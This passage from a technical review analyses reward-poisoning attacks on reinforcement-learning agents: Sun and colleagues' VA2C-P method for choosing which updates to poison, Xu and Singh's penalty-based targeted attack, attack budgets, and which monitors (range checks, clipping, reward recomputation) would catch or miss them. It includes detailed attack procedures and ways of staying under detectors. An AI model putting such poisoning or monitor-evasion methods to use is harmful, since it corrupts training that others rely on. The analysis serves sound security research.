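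In the runs behind this table, Xu and Singh let the attacker perturb rewards as much as its strategy required and measured the total perturbation afterwards. In other runs, they capped the total and stopped the attack once it reached the cap. The highest caps allowed an average perturbation of 7.5 in HalfCheetah and 0.3 in MountainCar.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues limit how fast the total change to the rewards grows with the number of episodes, but they set no fixed limit on the total. For an attacker who does not know the environment, their bound on the total grows with $H^{5/2}T^{3/4}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $T$ here is the number of episodes. Rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1, so the total can never exceed $HT$. Even with every other factor in the bound set to 1, the bound falls below this maximum only after $H^6$ episodes, which is $10^{18}$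 for episodes of 1,000 steps. The actual total may be far lower, but the theorem gives no useful figure for a training run of realistic length.

### What attack power allows

Sun and colleagues limit the attacker twice, by the share of updates poisoned and by the attack power within each poisoned batch. Attack power is a root mean square, so it allows a few large changes or many small ones. If the attacker changes $k$ of the $n$ rewards in a batch equally, each can move by

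$$\text{power} \times \sqrt{n/k}$$

The A2C learner updates on batches of 80 rewards. With a power of 0.5, the attacker can change all 80 rewards by 0.5 each, 20 of them by 1 each, or a single one by about 4.5. The first option changes the rewards by a total of 40 and the last by about 4.5, although both use the full power. In CartPole, where every genuine reward is 1, an attacker with this power can lower one reward in each batch to about −3.5.

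The two limits together cap the average perturbation, because the mean size of the changes in a batch can't exceed their root mean square. If all batches have the same length, poisoning 10% of updates at a power of 0.5 gives an average perturbation of at most 0.05.

At the same power, an attacker can change a single reward by more in a longer batch. Sun and colleagues' PPO learner updates once per episode, so with 1,000-step episodes, an attacker with a power of 0.5 can change one reward by almost 16.

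This matters for comparisons between attacks. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues adapted one of their own attacks to Sun and colleagues' limits, this time using C for batches, and ran both attacks against PPO in Swimmer with a power of 1. Without an attack, the agent averaged about 30 points per 1,000-step episode, or 0.03 per step. A power of 1 let the attacker change every reward by 1, more than 30 times the average reward per step. The comparison may show which attack is stronger under those limits, but the limits were loose.

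For attacks that change discrete actions instead of rewards, Sun and colleagues' printed formula doesn't match their example. The formula divides the number of changed actions by $\sqrt{n}$, so a power of 0.1 allows two changes in a batch of 500 actions. But they say this power lets the attacker flip up to 10% of the actions in CartPole, which would be 50. Dividing by $n$ would give the 10%, so anyone comparing results for their action attacks needs to check which version the code uses. The reward formula does not have this problem.

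### What a monitor would see

The usual reason for limiting an attack is stealth. Xu and colleagues write that attacks exceeding their limits are easy to detect, but they did not test their attacks against a detector. Whether an attack within the limits would go undetected depends on what the monitor checks.

The simplest monitor flags any reward the environment could not have produced. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) proposed this check after examining two earlier attacks, TrojDRL and SleeperNets, which plant behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. In the Atari game Q*bert, where the training rewards lie between 0 and 1, these attacks produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. The check catches such values without false alarms.

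For this monitor, the relevant measure is the per-step limit, compared with the range of single rewards rather than their average. In CartPole every genuine reward is 1, so any change is visible, and a penalty of 5 produces an impossible −4. LunarLander has a similar natural range per step, but landings and crashes produce much larger single rewards, so a change of 4 would usually go undetected. In HalfCheetah, subtracting 42 from a reward of 12 leaves −30. Xu and colleagues put the worst policies in that task at an average of about 0, so a monitor could flag −30 without exact bounds.

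Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed interval, which can disable an attack without detecting it. In the earlier example with states A and B, clipping to the interval from 0 to 1 turns the penalized reward for "go" back into 0, its true value. But clipping doesn't change the attacker's other option, a false reward of slightly more than 0.9 for each "wait", and the range check doesn't detect it either.

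This alternative works only because the agent can collect the false reward repeatedly. Rathbun and colleagues give an example in which it can't. The target action ends the episode at once, so an attacker who stays within the range can make it worth at most 1, while the other action, like "go", is worth 99 at a discount factor of 0.99.

Limiting the range of rewards an attack can use hinders it in some tasks but barely affects it in others. The earlier attacks were retested with PPO, with each forced to keep its rewards between the lowest and highest genuine rewards seen so far. In Q*bert, SleeperNets then produced the target action in 56% of cases with the trigger present, and TrojDRL did so in 23%. Both stayed below 2% in a simulated motorway merge but exceeded 99% in the game Breakout.

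Rathbun and colleagues' own attack, Q-Incept, keeps its false rewards within the range by design, and in Q*bert they looked just like genuine ones. It also rewrites the actions in the agent's training data, and when they removed that part, its success in a network defence task fell from 93% to below 5%. *TooBadRL* (2025), which describes another trigger-based attack, suggests setting the false reward to the largest one seen during an initial period without poisoning. A range check would miss this, but a monitor that counts how often the maximum occurs might catch it.

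Where the monitor reads the rewards also matters. In *When Critics Disagree*, the attacker subtracts small amounts from the rewards before the agent normalises them. Normalisation rescales genuine and false rewards together, so a monitor that reads only the rescaled values has no fixed range to check them against.

An attack can show up in total reward even when nobody inspects individual rewards. In Walker2d with an expert target, Xu and Singh's attack removes 9 points per step on average. If the agent's true reward is no more than about 5 per step, its recorded rewards average −4 or less, which gives a negative episode score, while Xu and colleagues put the worst score at 0. In MountainCar, an episode ends after 200 steps at −1 each, so the lowest true score is −200, but the attack's per-episode limit of 200 allows a recorded score of −400. With the random target in Acrobot, the average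 reward falls only from about −1 to −1.1, so the attack is visible mainly in the individual rewards of about −6.

The share of steps corrupted matters most to an auditor who can recompute rewards from the recorded states and actions. The size of a change doesn't matter to this auditor, because any mismatch exposes it. If the attacker corrupts 1% of steps, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false reward. This check works for a simulator whose reward code is available, but not when rewards are users' clicks or ratings, which can't be recomputed from states and actions.

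## Choosing which updates to poison

An attacker who can alter only some of a learner's batches has to decide which ones. At ICLR 2021, Sun and colleagues presented an attack designed to make this decision, called Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Critic Poison (VA2C-P). It was the first poisoning attack aimed at deep policy-gradient learners. It can steer a learner towards a target policy, but most of the experiments use the untargeted version.

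### An optimisation problem with the learner inside it

Suppose training lasts $K$ updates and the attacker may poison $C$ of them. At update $k$, the learner has collected a batch with true rewards $r_k$, which the attacker can replace with false rewards $\check r_k$. The learner's algorithm $f$ takes the old policy and the batch and returns a new policy. Ideally, the attacker would choose all its false rewards, from now until the end of training, to solve

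$$\min_{\check r_k,\dots,\check r_K}\ \sum_{j=k}^{K} L(\check\pi_j) \qquad\text{where}\qquad \check\pi_j = f(\check\pi_{j-1}, \check r_j)$$

The attacker tries to minimize the loss $L$, which is the learner's true expected return in an untargeted attack and the distance from the target policy in a policy teaching attack. The attacker must keep each poisoned batch within the attack power and poison at most $C$ batches in total.

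Sun and colleagues call this a sequential bilevel problem. It has two levels because the learner is optimising too, so to judge a set of false rewards, the attacker has to work out which policy the learner would get from them. Poisoning an image classifier's training data involves the same difficulty. In reinforcement learning, however, the new policy also collects the next batch of data, so the attacker would have to predict data that doesn't exist yet for every remaining update.

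An omniscient attacker could simulate that data, but the problem would still be NP-hard when $C$ is much smaller than $K$, so there is probably no efficient method that always finds the best choice of updates. Trying every choice is infeasible, since there are more than $10^{263}$ ways to pick 300 updates out of 1,000.

Sun and colleagues designed VA2C-P for an attacker who can't simulate future data or explore the environment beforehand. This attacker sees the environment only through the learner's batches, so it makes two smaller decisions instead, how to attack and when. For each new batch, it looks for the false rewards that would make the next policy as bad as possible. It estimates how much those rewards would change the policy, and uses them only if the change is large compared with what it could have achieved on earlier batches.

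### How much power it takes to change one update

The same update can produce two different policies: a clean one, $\pi'$, if the learner receives the true rewards, and a poisoned one, $\check\pi'$, if it receives the false ones. The policy discrepancy is the largest distance between their action probabilities in any state:

$$d^{\max}[\pi'\,\|\,\check\pi'] = \max_s\, d\bigl[\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\check\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\bigr]$$

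Here $d$ can be any measure of distance between probability distributions. A common choice is total variation, which for two actions is the absolute difference between the two policies' probabilities of taking either action. If the clean policy pushes the cart right with probability 0.6 in some state and the poisoned policy does so with probability 0.5, their distance in that state is 0.1.

The stability radius of an update is the smallest attack power that can cause a discrepancy of more than $\delta$:

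$$\phi_\delta = \inf\bigl\{\text{power} : \text{some poisoned batch within it gives } d^{\max}[\pi'\,\|\,\check\pi'] > \delta\bigr\}$$

An update with a small radius is vulnerable. The radius depends on the learning algorithm, the current policy and the batch, so it changes during training.

A very simple learner shows how much it can change. Suppose there is one state with two actions, and each episode lasts one step. A plain policy-gradient learner has a single parameter, the log-odds of the first action, which it takes with probability $p$. If the learning rate is $\alpha$ and the batch contains both actions in their expected proportions, then for small changes the radius is

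$$\phi_\delta \approx \frac{\delta}{\alpha\,[p(1-p)]^{3/2}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this gives 0.8 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 3.7 when $p$ is 0.9. Moving the policy by the same amount takes more than four times as much power at the higher value. An attacker that can choose when to attack this learner should therefore do so while $p$ is still near 0.5.

For a neural network, finding the radius would require searching over attack powers at every update. VA2C-P avoids this by fixing the power and estimating how large a discrepancy the attacker can cause with it. If the discrepancy exceeds $\delta$, the radius can't be larger than that power. The attacker also can't check every state, so the algorithm averages the distance over the states in the batch instead of taking the maximum.

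### The rule for spending the budget

The attacker keeps a list of the discrepancies it could have caused so far, including those for batches it left alone. If it has already poisoned $c$ batches by update $k$, it poisons the new one when its discrepancy is at or above this quantile of the list:

$$1 - \frac{C-c}{K-k}$$

The fraction is the number of updates the attacker may still poison divided by the number of updates remaining. Suppose there are 1,000 updates and the attacker may poison 300. If it has poisoned 200 by update 500, it can poison 100 of the remaining 500, so it poisons a batch if the discrepancy is in the top 20% so far. If it had poisoned only 50 by then, it could poison 250 of the remaining 500, so it would poison a batch if the discrepancy were in the top 50%.

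One of the published listings instead compares the discrepancy with the "$(C-c)/(K-k)$-th largest" value in the list. That fraction is normally less than 1, so no such value exists, and the quantile version must be the intended one.

The rule compares each batch only with earlier ones, so it works poorly if vulnerability has a trend. If the discrepancies rose steadily, every batch would set a new record, and the attacker would use up its 300 chances in roughly the first 300 updates, before the most vulnerable batches arrived. If the discrepancies fell steadily, every new batch would rank last. The attacker would poison the first batch, since there are no earlier ones to compare it with, and then wait until about update 700, when it would have enough chances left to poison every remaining batch. By then it would have missed nearly all the most vulnerable batches.

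The one-state learner follows the second pattern if its policy becomes steadily more deterministic. Real training is noisier, and the poisoning may keep the policy from becoming deterministic, so neither extreme is likely. The rule should work best when vulnerability rises and falls without a strong trend.

### What a small discrepancy guarantees

A theorem connects the discrepancy to the damage. In their main text, Sun and colleagues write that poison weaker than the stability radius can't lower the policy's value by more than some multiple of $\delta^2\gamma\max|A|/(1-\gamma)^2$. The proof in the appendix arrives at a bound with two terms:

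$$\eta(\pi') - \eta(\check\pi') \;\le\; \frac{4\delta^2\gamma\,\max_{s,a}|A(s,a)|}{(1-\gamma)^2} \;+\; 2\delta\sum_s g(s)\max_a|A(s,a)|$$

Here $\eta$ is a policy's expected discounted return, $A$ is the advantage under the clean policy, and $g(s)$ is the discounted number of times the clean policy visits state $s$. The second term accounts for the poisoned policy choosing different actions in the states that the clean policy visits, and the first accounts for the different states the poisoned policy reaches as a result.

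The visits $g(s)$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99. If no advantage is larger than 1 and $\delta$ is 0.001, the first term is about 0.04 and the second can be as large as 0.2. With the same discount factor and limit on the advantages, the second term, which is missing from the main text, can be the larger one whenever $\delta$ is below about 0.005.

The bound needs the second term. Suppose a single state repeats forever and the clean policy picks each of two actions half the time, one with an advantage of 1 and the other with an advantage of −1. If the attacker moves 0.001 of probability from the better action to the worse one, the learner loses 0.002 per step, or 0.2 in total, which equals the second term. Halving $\delta$ halves this loss but quarters a bound proportional to $\delta^2$, so the version in the main text is false for small enough $\delta$.

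The full bound still holds at larger values of $\delta$, but it soon becomes too loose to be useful. With the same discount factor and advantages, it reaches about 109 at $\delta = 0.05$. A perfect episode of CartPole has a discounted return of 99.3, so a bound of 109 would not exclude any possible outcome in that environment.

The more serious problem for the attacker is that the theorem shows only that a small discrepancy can do little harm, not that a large one does much. This is a reason to skip batches with a small discrepancy, but not evidence that poisoning the others will work. The theorem also concerns the maximum discrepancy over all states, while the algorithm uses the average over visited states. That average may barely change even if the policy has changed completely in one rarely visited state.

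### Finding the most damaging rewards

To choose the false rewards, the attacker has to predict the true score of a policy that has never acted, using actions that the current policy took. Importance sampling makes this possible by reweighting the recorded actions. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take some action, that action counts twice. Such estimates vary a lot when there are few episodes, so the attacker subtracts a predicted return, as an actor-critic learner does. It then tries to minimise

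$$\hat\eta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} \frac{\check\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}\,\bigl(G_t - \tilde V(s_t)\bigr)$$

where $n$ is the number of steps in the batch, $G_t$ is the true return and $\tilde V$ is the attacker's own value network. Sun and colleagues call this network the adversarial critic.

Suppose the current policy pushed the cart right with a probability of 0.5, and the return was 40 when the critic had predicted 30, so the push did better than expected by 10. If the poisoned policy would choose that push with a probability of 0.4, the push contributes 8 to the sum. At 0.6, it would contribute 12. The attacker therefore prefers rewards that make the push less likely. If the push had done worse than expected, the attacker would prefer rewards that make it more likely.

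The attacker needs its own critic because the learner's critic is trained on altered rewards and stops predicting the task's true returns reliably. The attacker sees each batch before altering it, so it can fit its critic to the true returns. As training goes on, the attacker's critic may become more accurate than the learner's.

For a white-box attacker, the whole procedure on one batch is as follows:

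1. The attacker copies the learner's parameters and fits its critic to the true returns.
2. It simulates the learner's update with the true rewards, which gives the clean next policy.
3. It raises one reward in the batch by a small amount, simulates the update again and notes how the predicted score changes. It does this separately for every reward in the batch.
4. It shifts all the rewards a little in the direction that lowers the predicted score. If the changes now exceed the attack power, it shrinks them all by the same factor.
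5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the predicted score settles or it reaches a set number of rounds. Then it compares the clean and poisoned policies and applies the quantile rule.

Step 3 estimates a gradient by finite differences. If raising a reward by 0.01 raises the predicted score from 2.000 to 2.003, the slope for that reward is 0.3, and the attacker should lower the reward. Step 4 is projected gradient descent. If the attack power is 0.5 and the changes have a root mean square of 0.8, the attacker multiplies each change by 0.625 to get back within the limit.

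For the plain policy gradient, the attacker can skip the trial and error, because a formula gives the effect of each reward on the new parameters $\theta'$:

$$\frac{\partial\theta'}{\partial r_t} \;\propto\; \sum_{i\le t}\gamma^{\,t-i}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$$

The sum runs over all the actions that get credit for the reward. PPO has no such formula. The learner approximately solves an optimisation problem for the new policy by taking several gradient steps on a clipped objective, so Sun and colleagues used finite differences.

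Finite differences take a lot of computation. With the A2C learner's batches of 80 rewards, each pass through step 3 takes 80 simulated updates, so a search that needs ten passes takes about 800 for each update the learner makes. For a PPO learner that has just finished a 1,000-step episode, ten passes take 10,000. The attacker must do this work even for batches it decides not to poison, because it has to design the poison before it can measure the discrepancy.

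The simulated updates require no new data from the environment, and the networks in these experiments are small, with two layers of 64 units. The computation would be a serious obstacle for the much larger networks that play Atari games from pixels. An attacker could in principle reduce it by differentiating through the learner's gradient steps, which gives all the slopes at once but takes a lot of memory. Xu and colleagues object that the attacker needs more computation than the learner, and Sun and colleagues themselves list the computational burden among the reasons poisoning remains difficult in practice.

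### When the attacker cannot see the parameters

A black-box attacker can't copy the learner's parameters in step 1, so it trains a stand-in, which Sun and colleagues call the imitating policy. After each of the learner's updates, the attacker updates the stand-in with the same learning algorithm and the same batch that the learner received. It then designs its poison against the stand-in and relies on the poison also working on the learner. Sun and colleagues justify this with earlier research in which attacks designed on one network often worked on another.

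The published listing for this version also appears to swap the stand-in's updates. It gives the stand-in the clean next policy after the attacker sends a poisoned batch, and the poisoned next policy after the attacker sends a clean one. This would make the stand-in diverge from the learner at every step. In the accompanying text, the stand-in correctly learns from whatever the learner received.

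The black-box attack still lowered the learner's reward in the experiments, though by less than the white-box attack. But even this attacker knows the learning algorithm, an assumption that Sun and colleagues took from Behzadan and Munir's work on DQN. The experiments therefore don't show how much a wrong guess about the algorithm would weaken the attack. To simulate the learner faithfully, the attacker would also need details such as the learning rate, the number of gradient steps per batch and any rescaling of the advantages.

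VA2C-P is mainly for on-policy learners. If the learner has a replay buffer, the attacker can't design poison for the next update unless it knows which steps the learner will sample. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker can see and alter each sample as the learner draws it. Under this assumption, the attack significantly reduced a SAC learner's reward.

The attacker in that test poisoned every update, with a power of 0.6, and didn't have to choose among them. The result therefore supports the method for finding false rewards but doesn't test the quantile rule. It also contradicts the claim by Xu and colleagues that the attack works only on on-policy algorithms, although the attacker had unusually strong access, controlling every sample the learner drew. Sun and colleagues suggest that an attacker who can reach only the buffer could alter or insert steps there, but the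 SAC experiment doesn't test this.

### Results against four learning algorithms

The main experiments used CartPole, LunarLander, Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, and averaged results over ten random seeds. The learners were the plain policy gradient, A2C, PPO and ACKTR, a relative of A2C that adjusts each update to how strongly the parameters affect the policy. Each learner made 1,000 updates. The plain policy gradient and PPO updated after every episode, and A2C and ACKTR updated every 80 steps.

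Sun and colleagues compared four conditions, for different ratios of $C$ to $K$:

| Condition | Which batches the attacker poisons | How it chooses the change |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | – |
| Random | $C$ at random | in a random direction, at full power |
| Critic only (AC-P) | $C$ at random | adversarial critic |
| Full attack (VA2C-P) | those that pass the quantile rule | adversarial critic |

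Both attacks that used the critic lowered the learner's reward more than random poisoning did, and the full attack did better than the critic-only version in almost all cases. The full and critic-only attacks differ only in when they poison, so the gap between their results shows how much the quantile rule adds. That gap must shrink to zero as $C$ approaches $K$, because both attackers then poison every batch.

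Random poisoning often had little effect, and in the cases mentioned earlier it helped the learner, perhaps because false rewards led it to abandon a mediocre policy it would otherwise have kept. As a control, the random condition shows that the damage in the other two conditions doesn't come simply from adding noise to the training data.

In videos of A2C learning Hopper, the simulated leg moves almost the same way under random poisoning as it does without an attack. Under VA2C-P with the same limits, it fails to hop forward.

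The comparison includes attacks on states and actions as well as on rewards, so the finding that the full attack is best doesn't come from reward poisoning alone. In a separate test, an attacker who could alter all three, and chose the most vulnerable one at each update, did significantly better than an attacker restricted to one, so rewards are not always the best target.

Second, some of the training runs were short. Sun and colleagues trained A2C for 80,000 steps on Hopper, while Xu and colleagues trained their agents for 600,000 steps on Walker2d, a similar task. An attack that keeps an agent from learning in its first 80,000 steps may only delay its learning. To test this, experimenters would have to continue training after the attacker had used up its budget and see whether the agent recovered.

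### A large change need not be a harmful one

The quantile rule ranks batches by how much the attacker can change the policy, regardless of how the change affects the score. An attacker may easily switch the learner between two almost equally good actions and gain nothing, while a much smaller shift in probability could end the episode when the pole is about to fall. Sun and colleagues answer that a bigger change in the policy could cause a bigger loss if the largest advantage stays roughly constant during training. But the advantages in their bound are maxima over all states, and the attacker's changes may fall in states where the choice of action matters little.

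The objection loses some of its force because the attacker measures the change that its own search found most harmful, so most of the discrepancies on its list should come from changes in a bad direction. Still, the attacker could use a more direct rule. Its search already computes the predicted scores of the clean and poisoned policies, so it could rank batches by the difference between those scores with no additional simulation. The experiments compare the discrepancy rule only with random timing, so they don't show whether ranking by predicted damage would have been better. The discrepancy may be preferable because the predictions are noisy.

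### Looking only one update ahead

VA2C-P greedily chooses the false rewards that do the most harm to the next policy, without considering later policies. The attacker can therefore make the mistake described earlier and steer the learner onto a path to higher rewards. The critic reduces this risk because it evaluates an action by the whole return that followed, not only the next reward. But it has no information about states that no rollout has reached, so the mistake is still possible.

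Even for the next policy alone, the predicted score is an approximation. It accounts for how the action probabilities change in the recorded states, but not for the different states that the new policy will visit. The approximation is good when one update changes the policy only slightly, so an attacker looking for the largest possible change tends to make it less accurate.

In reply, Sun and colleagues first point out that a greedy attack always respects the attacker's limits, so it is a valid solution to the full problem even if it isn't the best one. They then derive a condition that the greedy attack must meet if it is to be the best. For two updates with parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the condition is

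$$\frac{\partial\eta(\theta_2)}{\partial\theta_2}\,\frac{\partial\theta_2}{\partial\theta_1}\,\frac{\partial\theta_1}{\partial\check r_1} \;=\; \zeta\;\frac{\partial\eta(\theta_1)}{\partial\theta_1}\,\frac{\partial\theta_1}{\partial\check r_1}$$

for some number $\zeta$. The right-hand side contains the effect of the first batch's false rewards on the first new policy. The left-hand side is their effect on the second, leaving aside that they also influence which rewards the learner collects in between. The two must lie along the same line. If changing one reward hurts the first policy most while changing a different reward hurts the second most, the greedy choice was not optimal.

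The attacker can't use this condition when deciding whether to poison an update, because the left-hand side depends on a batch that the learner hasn't collected yet. It can only check afterwards whether an earlier choice might have been the best. Sun and colleagues suggest that this check could help the attacker adjust later decisions, but VA2C-P as they specify it doesn't include one. The condition is also only necessary, not sufficient, so a choice that meets it may still be poor.

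The derivation also requires conditions far from those in the experiments, namely deterministic policies, a deterministic environment and rewards that vary smoothly with the policy's parameters. Policy-gradient agents usually sample their actions from a distribution, as Sun and colleagues stress when explaining why an attack designed for DQN fails against such agents. In CartPole, the agent has only two actions and a deterministic policy switches abruptly between them, so its behavior does not vary smoothly with its parameters. The derivation also sets $C$ equal to $K$, so it does not address which updates to poison.

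The comparison with random poisoning is therefore better evidence for the greedy approach than the theory is. In the tasks tested, an attacker that looked one update ahead usually did more damage than one that poisoned at random. These results don't show how far VA2C-P falls short of the best possible attack, because the attacker can't compute that attack.

### Seeing the whole batch first

VA2C-P chooses all the false rewards in a batch together, after the learner has collected the batch. Xu and colleagues argue that this is impossible when the learner takes in each reward as it arrives, since the attacker can't change what the learner has already received. Xu and Singh repeat the point in their work on targeted attacks. In the recommender example, someone who fakes clicks has to decide on each click before seeing the rest of the batch.

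Sun and colleagues also consider an attacker who breaks into the temporary store where the learner keeps its rollouts until the update. This attacker can use VA2C-P even when rewards arrive one at a time. An attacker who intercepts signals between the environment and the learner can use it only if the signals arrive in complete batches, for example when separate machines collect the rollouts and send them to a central learner.

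In both cases, the attacker also has to finish its hundreds or thousands of simulated updates before the learner performs the real one. Unless the attacker has far more computing power than the learner, training will slow down noticeably, and the delay alone might lead an operator to investigate. A white-box attacker also needs to read the learner's parameters before every update. Someone with that much access might be able to change the parameters directly, which would be simpler than poisoning the rewards.

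In the Swimmer comparison described earlier, Xu and colleagues report that their own attack achieved better results with less computation. But that comparison used loose limits, and choosing updates and rewards carefully should matter most under tight limits, where each poisoned batch must have a larger effect.

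## Training the agent on an altered reward function

VA2C-P puts most of its effort into predicting the learner's next policy. In 2023, Xu and Singh proposed an attack that predicts nothing. The attacker holds a target policy, watches each state and action during training, and subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance between the agent's action and the target action:

$$\hat R(s,a) = R(s,a) - \Delta\, d\bigl(a,\pi_\dagger(s)\bigr)$$

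Here $d$ is the action distance, which is 0 or 1 for discrete actions. For continuous actions, it is the straight-line distance between the two actions divided by the largest possible distance. If $\Delta$ is 50 and the agent's action is a fifth of the largest possible distance from the target action, the agent loses 10 points at that step.

The rule for altering rewards stays the same throughout training, so the agent in effect learns in an ordinary environment with a false reward function. Xu and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022 as the adversarial MDP attack. They designed it for attackers who only want to lower the agent's score.

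Unlike Sun and colleagues' black-box attacker, this one doesn't know the learning algorithm. It needs no model of the environment, and it doesn't need to know the true reward function, since it only subtracts from whatever reward arrives. At each step, it only has to look up the target action and do one multiplication. When Xu and Singh tested their attack on PPO in Swimmer, it was about as effective as VA2C-P and ran about 50 times faster. However, the target policy took the same action in every state, and the attacker could poison every update, so VA2C-P didn't need its method for choosing which ones to poison.

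### The argument for a small total cost

The attack has to work on learners that the attacker knows nothing about. Xu and Singh therefore reason from what any competent learner would do, much as Rakhsha and colleagues did for small environments. Their argument has four premises:

1. In any environment that an efficient learner can learn, its actions are close to optimal for most of training. With probability at least $1-p$, their average distance from the optimal actions is at most $\delta$, where $\delta$ and $p$ are both small.
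2. The environment with the altered rewards is one that the learner can learn.
3. The target policy is the best policy under the altered rewards.
4. The attacker changes a reward by at most $\Delta$ times the action distance, so it leaves the rewards for target actions alone.

By the first three premises, the agent's average distance from the target is at most $\delta$ in all but a fraction $p$ of training runs. In the remaining runs it can be as large as 1, because no action distance exceeds 1. The expected average distance is therefore at most $\delta + p$. Each step costs the attacker at most $\Delta$ times the distance, so over $T$ steps the expected total perturbation $C$ satisfies

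$$C \le (\delta + p)\,T\,\Delta$$

Xu and Singh trained agents on HalfCheetah for 600,000 steps. With $\Delta = 50$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $p = 0.02$, the bound on the total change to the rewards is $0.07 \times 600{,}000 \times 50$, or 2.1 million, which is 3.5 per step. Changing every reward by 50 would bring the total to 30 million. The bound applies to the average over many runs, so the total could still be nearly 30 million in a single run in which the agent never learns the target.

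The values of $\delta$ and $p$ in this example are made up, because nobody has derived them for PPO, TD3 or DQN in any of these tasks. Exploration alone sets a minimum for $\delta$. A DQN agent that picks one of three actions at random 10% of the time takes a non-target action on 6.7% of steps, even after it has learned the target policy perfectly. The theorem explains why an attack requires little change to the rewards once the agent follows the target policy, but an attacker can't use it to predict whether the agent will do so. Once an experimenter has measured the average distance, the bound adds nothing, because that distance gives the exact amount of change.

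### Why the attacker doesn't reward the target action

An attacker could also add $\Delta$ to the reward for every target action and still subtract $\Delta$ for every other action. Xu and Singh call this the greedy target attack and use it as a baseline for discrete actions. It changes every reward by $\Delta$, so the total change is $\Delta T$ regardless of how often the agent takes target actions.

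The difference matters when the attacker has a fixed budget. In one MountainCar test, $\Delta$ was 3 and the attacker had to stop once the total perturbation reached 0.3 times the total number of training steps. The greedy attack uses up this budget in the first tenth of training. The penalty-only attack lasts until the end of training if the average action distance stays at or below 0.1.

The greedy attack's effect also fades faster after the attacker stops. MountainCar normally gives −1 per step, but the greedy attack raises this to +2 for each target action. When the attack ends, those actions return to −1, and the agent lowers its estimate of their value at every step. Under the penalty-only attack, target actions give −1 both during and after the attack. The agent gets evidence that the penalties have ended only when it takes a non-target action, which an agent that has learned the target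 behavior seldom does. In the training logs, agents drifted away from the target much sooner and faster after the greedy attack than after the penalty-only one.

Rewarding the target can even defeat the attacker's purpose if the agent controls how long an episode lasts. Suppose the target policy in CartPole drops the pole after 10 steps, while a rival policy keeps it up for all 500 steps by departing from the target on 30% of them. With $\Delta = 5$, the two policies would score as follows:

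| Attack | Target policy | Rival policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 500 |
| Penalty only | 10 | −250 |
| Greedy | 60 | 1,500 |

Under the greedy attack, the rival gains 6 points for each of its 350 target actions and loses 4 for each of the other 150, a net gain of 1,500 points. The agent still does best by balancing the pole.

When all episodes have the same length, the greedy attack can make the target optimal with changes half as large, because it separates target actions from other actions by $2\Delta$. An attacker who has to keep each change small but is willing to make many may prefer it.

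### The shape of the penalty for continuous actions

With continuous actions, the attacker also has to decide how the penalty depends on the distance between the agent's action and the target action. The neighbourhood target attack, another of Xu and Singh's baselines, subtracts the full $\Delta$ if that distance exceeds some radius and nothing otherwise.

A task with a single state illustrates the effect of the linear penalty. The action $a$ is a number between 0 and 1, the true reward is $4a$, and the target action is 0.2. The attacker uses $\Delta = 5$. For any action above 0.2, the altered reward is $4a - 5(a - 0.2) = 1 - a$, so every small decrease in the action towards 0.2 raises the reward.

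With a step-shaped penalty and a radius of 0.1, an action of 0.5 yields a reward of −3 and an action of 0.6 yields −2.6. Both actions incur the same penalty, so the true reward leads the agent away from the target. If the agent finds the penalty-free zone, it settles on 0.3, the edge with the higher true reward, and misses the target by 0.1.

A smaller radius reduces this error but makes the zone harder to find. In HalfCheetah an action consists of six torques, each between −1 and 1. If the target action is near the middle of that range, only about one random action in 900 comes within a distance of 0.1.

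The linear penalty also has a sharp corner at the target action, which holds the agent at exactly 0.2 as long as $\Delta$ is above 4, the slope of the true reward. Below 4, the best action is 1, as it would be without an attack. A smooth penalty such as $5(a-0.2)^2$ is almost flat near the target, so the true reward rises faster than the penalty there and the agent settles on 0.6.

In HalfCheetah, the neighbourhood attack had a higher attack cost than the linear one and left the agent farther from the target. Xu and Singh tested two radii, which they describe as "the same or twice the radius of the action space". Taken literally, the larger radius would leave no action to penalise. If they mean the range of a single torque on either side of zero, the radii are about 0.2 and 0.4 in action distance, which still leaves a wide zone without penalties. Their results therefore support choosing the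 linear penalty over one with a wide penalty-free zone, but the case against narrow zones rests on the argument about exploration.

### A theorem about the target's margin

Xu and Singh also prove that, among the altered reward functions that satisfy the last three premises above for the same $\Delta$, $\delta$ and $p$, theirs gives the target policy the largest possible margin over every other policy.

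The proof compares the target with one rival policy $\pi$ at a time. The attacker can't change the target's score, because it leaves target actions alone. It can lower the rival's score by at most $\Delta$ times $D(\pi,\pi_\dagger)$, the total action distance that the rival is expected to build up in an episode. Writing $V$ for a policy's true expected score and $\hat V$ for its score under the altered rewards, this gives

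$$\hat V^{\pi_\dagger} - \hat V^{\pi} \;\le\; V^{\pi_\dagger} - V^{\pi} + \Delta\, D(\pi,\pi_\dagger)$$

The linear penalty turns this into an equality for every rival, so no other attack in the set can do better. One inequality in the published proof is backwards, but the conclusion holds once it is corrected.

The theorem concerns the target's smallest margin over any rival, which is not very informative when actions are continuous. A rival whose actions differ only slightly from the target's gets almost the same score, so the smallest margin is essentially zero for any attack in the set. Comparing the target with each rival separately is more informative.

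The result also depends heavily on how the set is defined. Attacks in the set may change a reward by at most $\Delta$ times the distance, and the linear penalty always subtracts this maximum. Subtracting the full $\Delta$ from every action except the exact target would give larger margins with the same per-step limit. That attack is outside the set, and an agent could hardly learn from it, because the agent would almost never choose the exact target action. So the theorem doesn't show that a linear penalty is better than other shapes. The evidence for that is the argument about learning and the experiments.

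In the 2025 version of their paper, Xu and Singh say the attack needs the smallest change per step of any in their framework. An attack outside that framework can need much smaller changes, as in the earlier example with states A and B when the attacker could also alter the other rewards.

### How large the penalty has to be

For the target to be the best policy from every state, the penalty has to cancel the advantage of every other action:

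$$\Delta\, d\bigl(a,\pi_\dagger(s)\bigr) \ge A^{\pi_\dagger}(s,a) \quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } a$$

This is essentially the condition behind the closed-form penalty in the tabular setting, except that a single number now has to be large enough for the worst case. The attacker cannot calculate that number without knowing the advantages.

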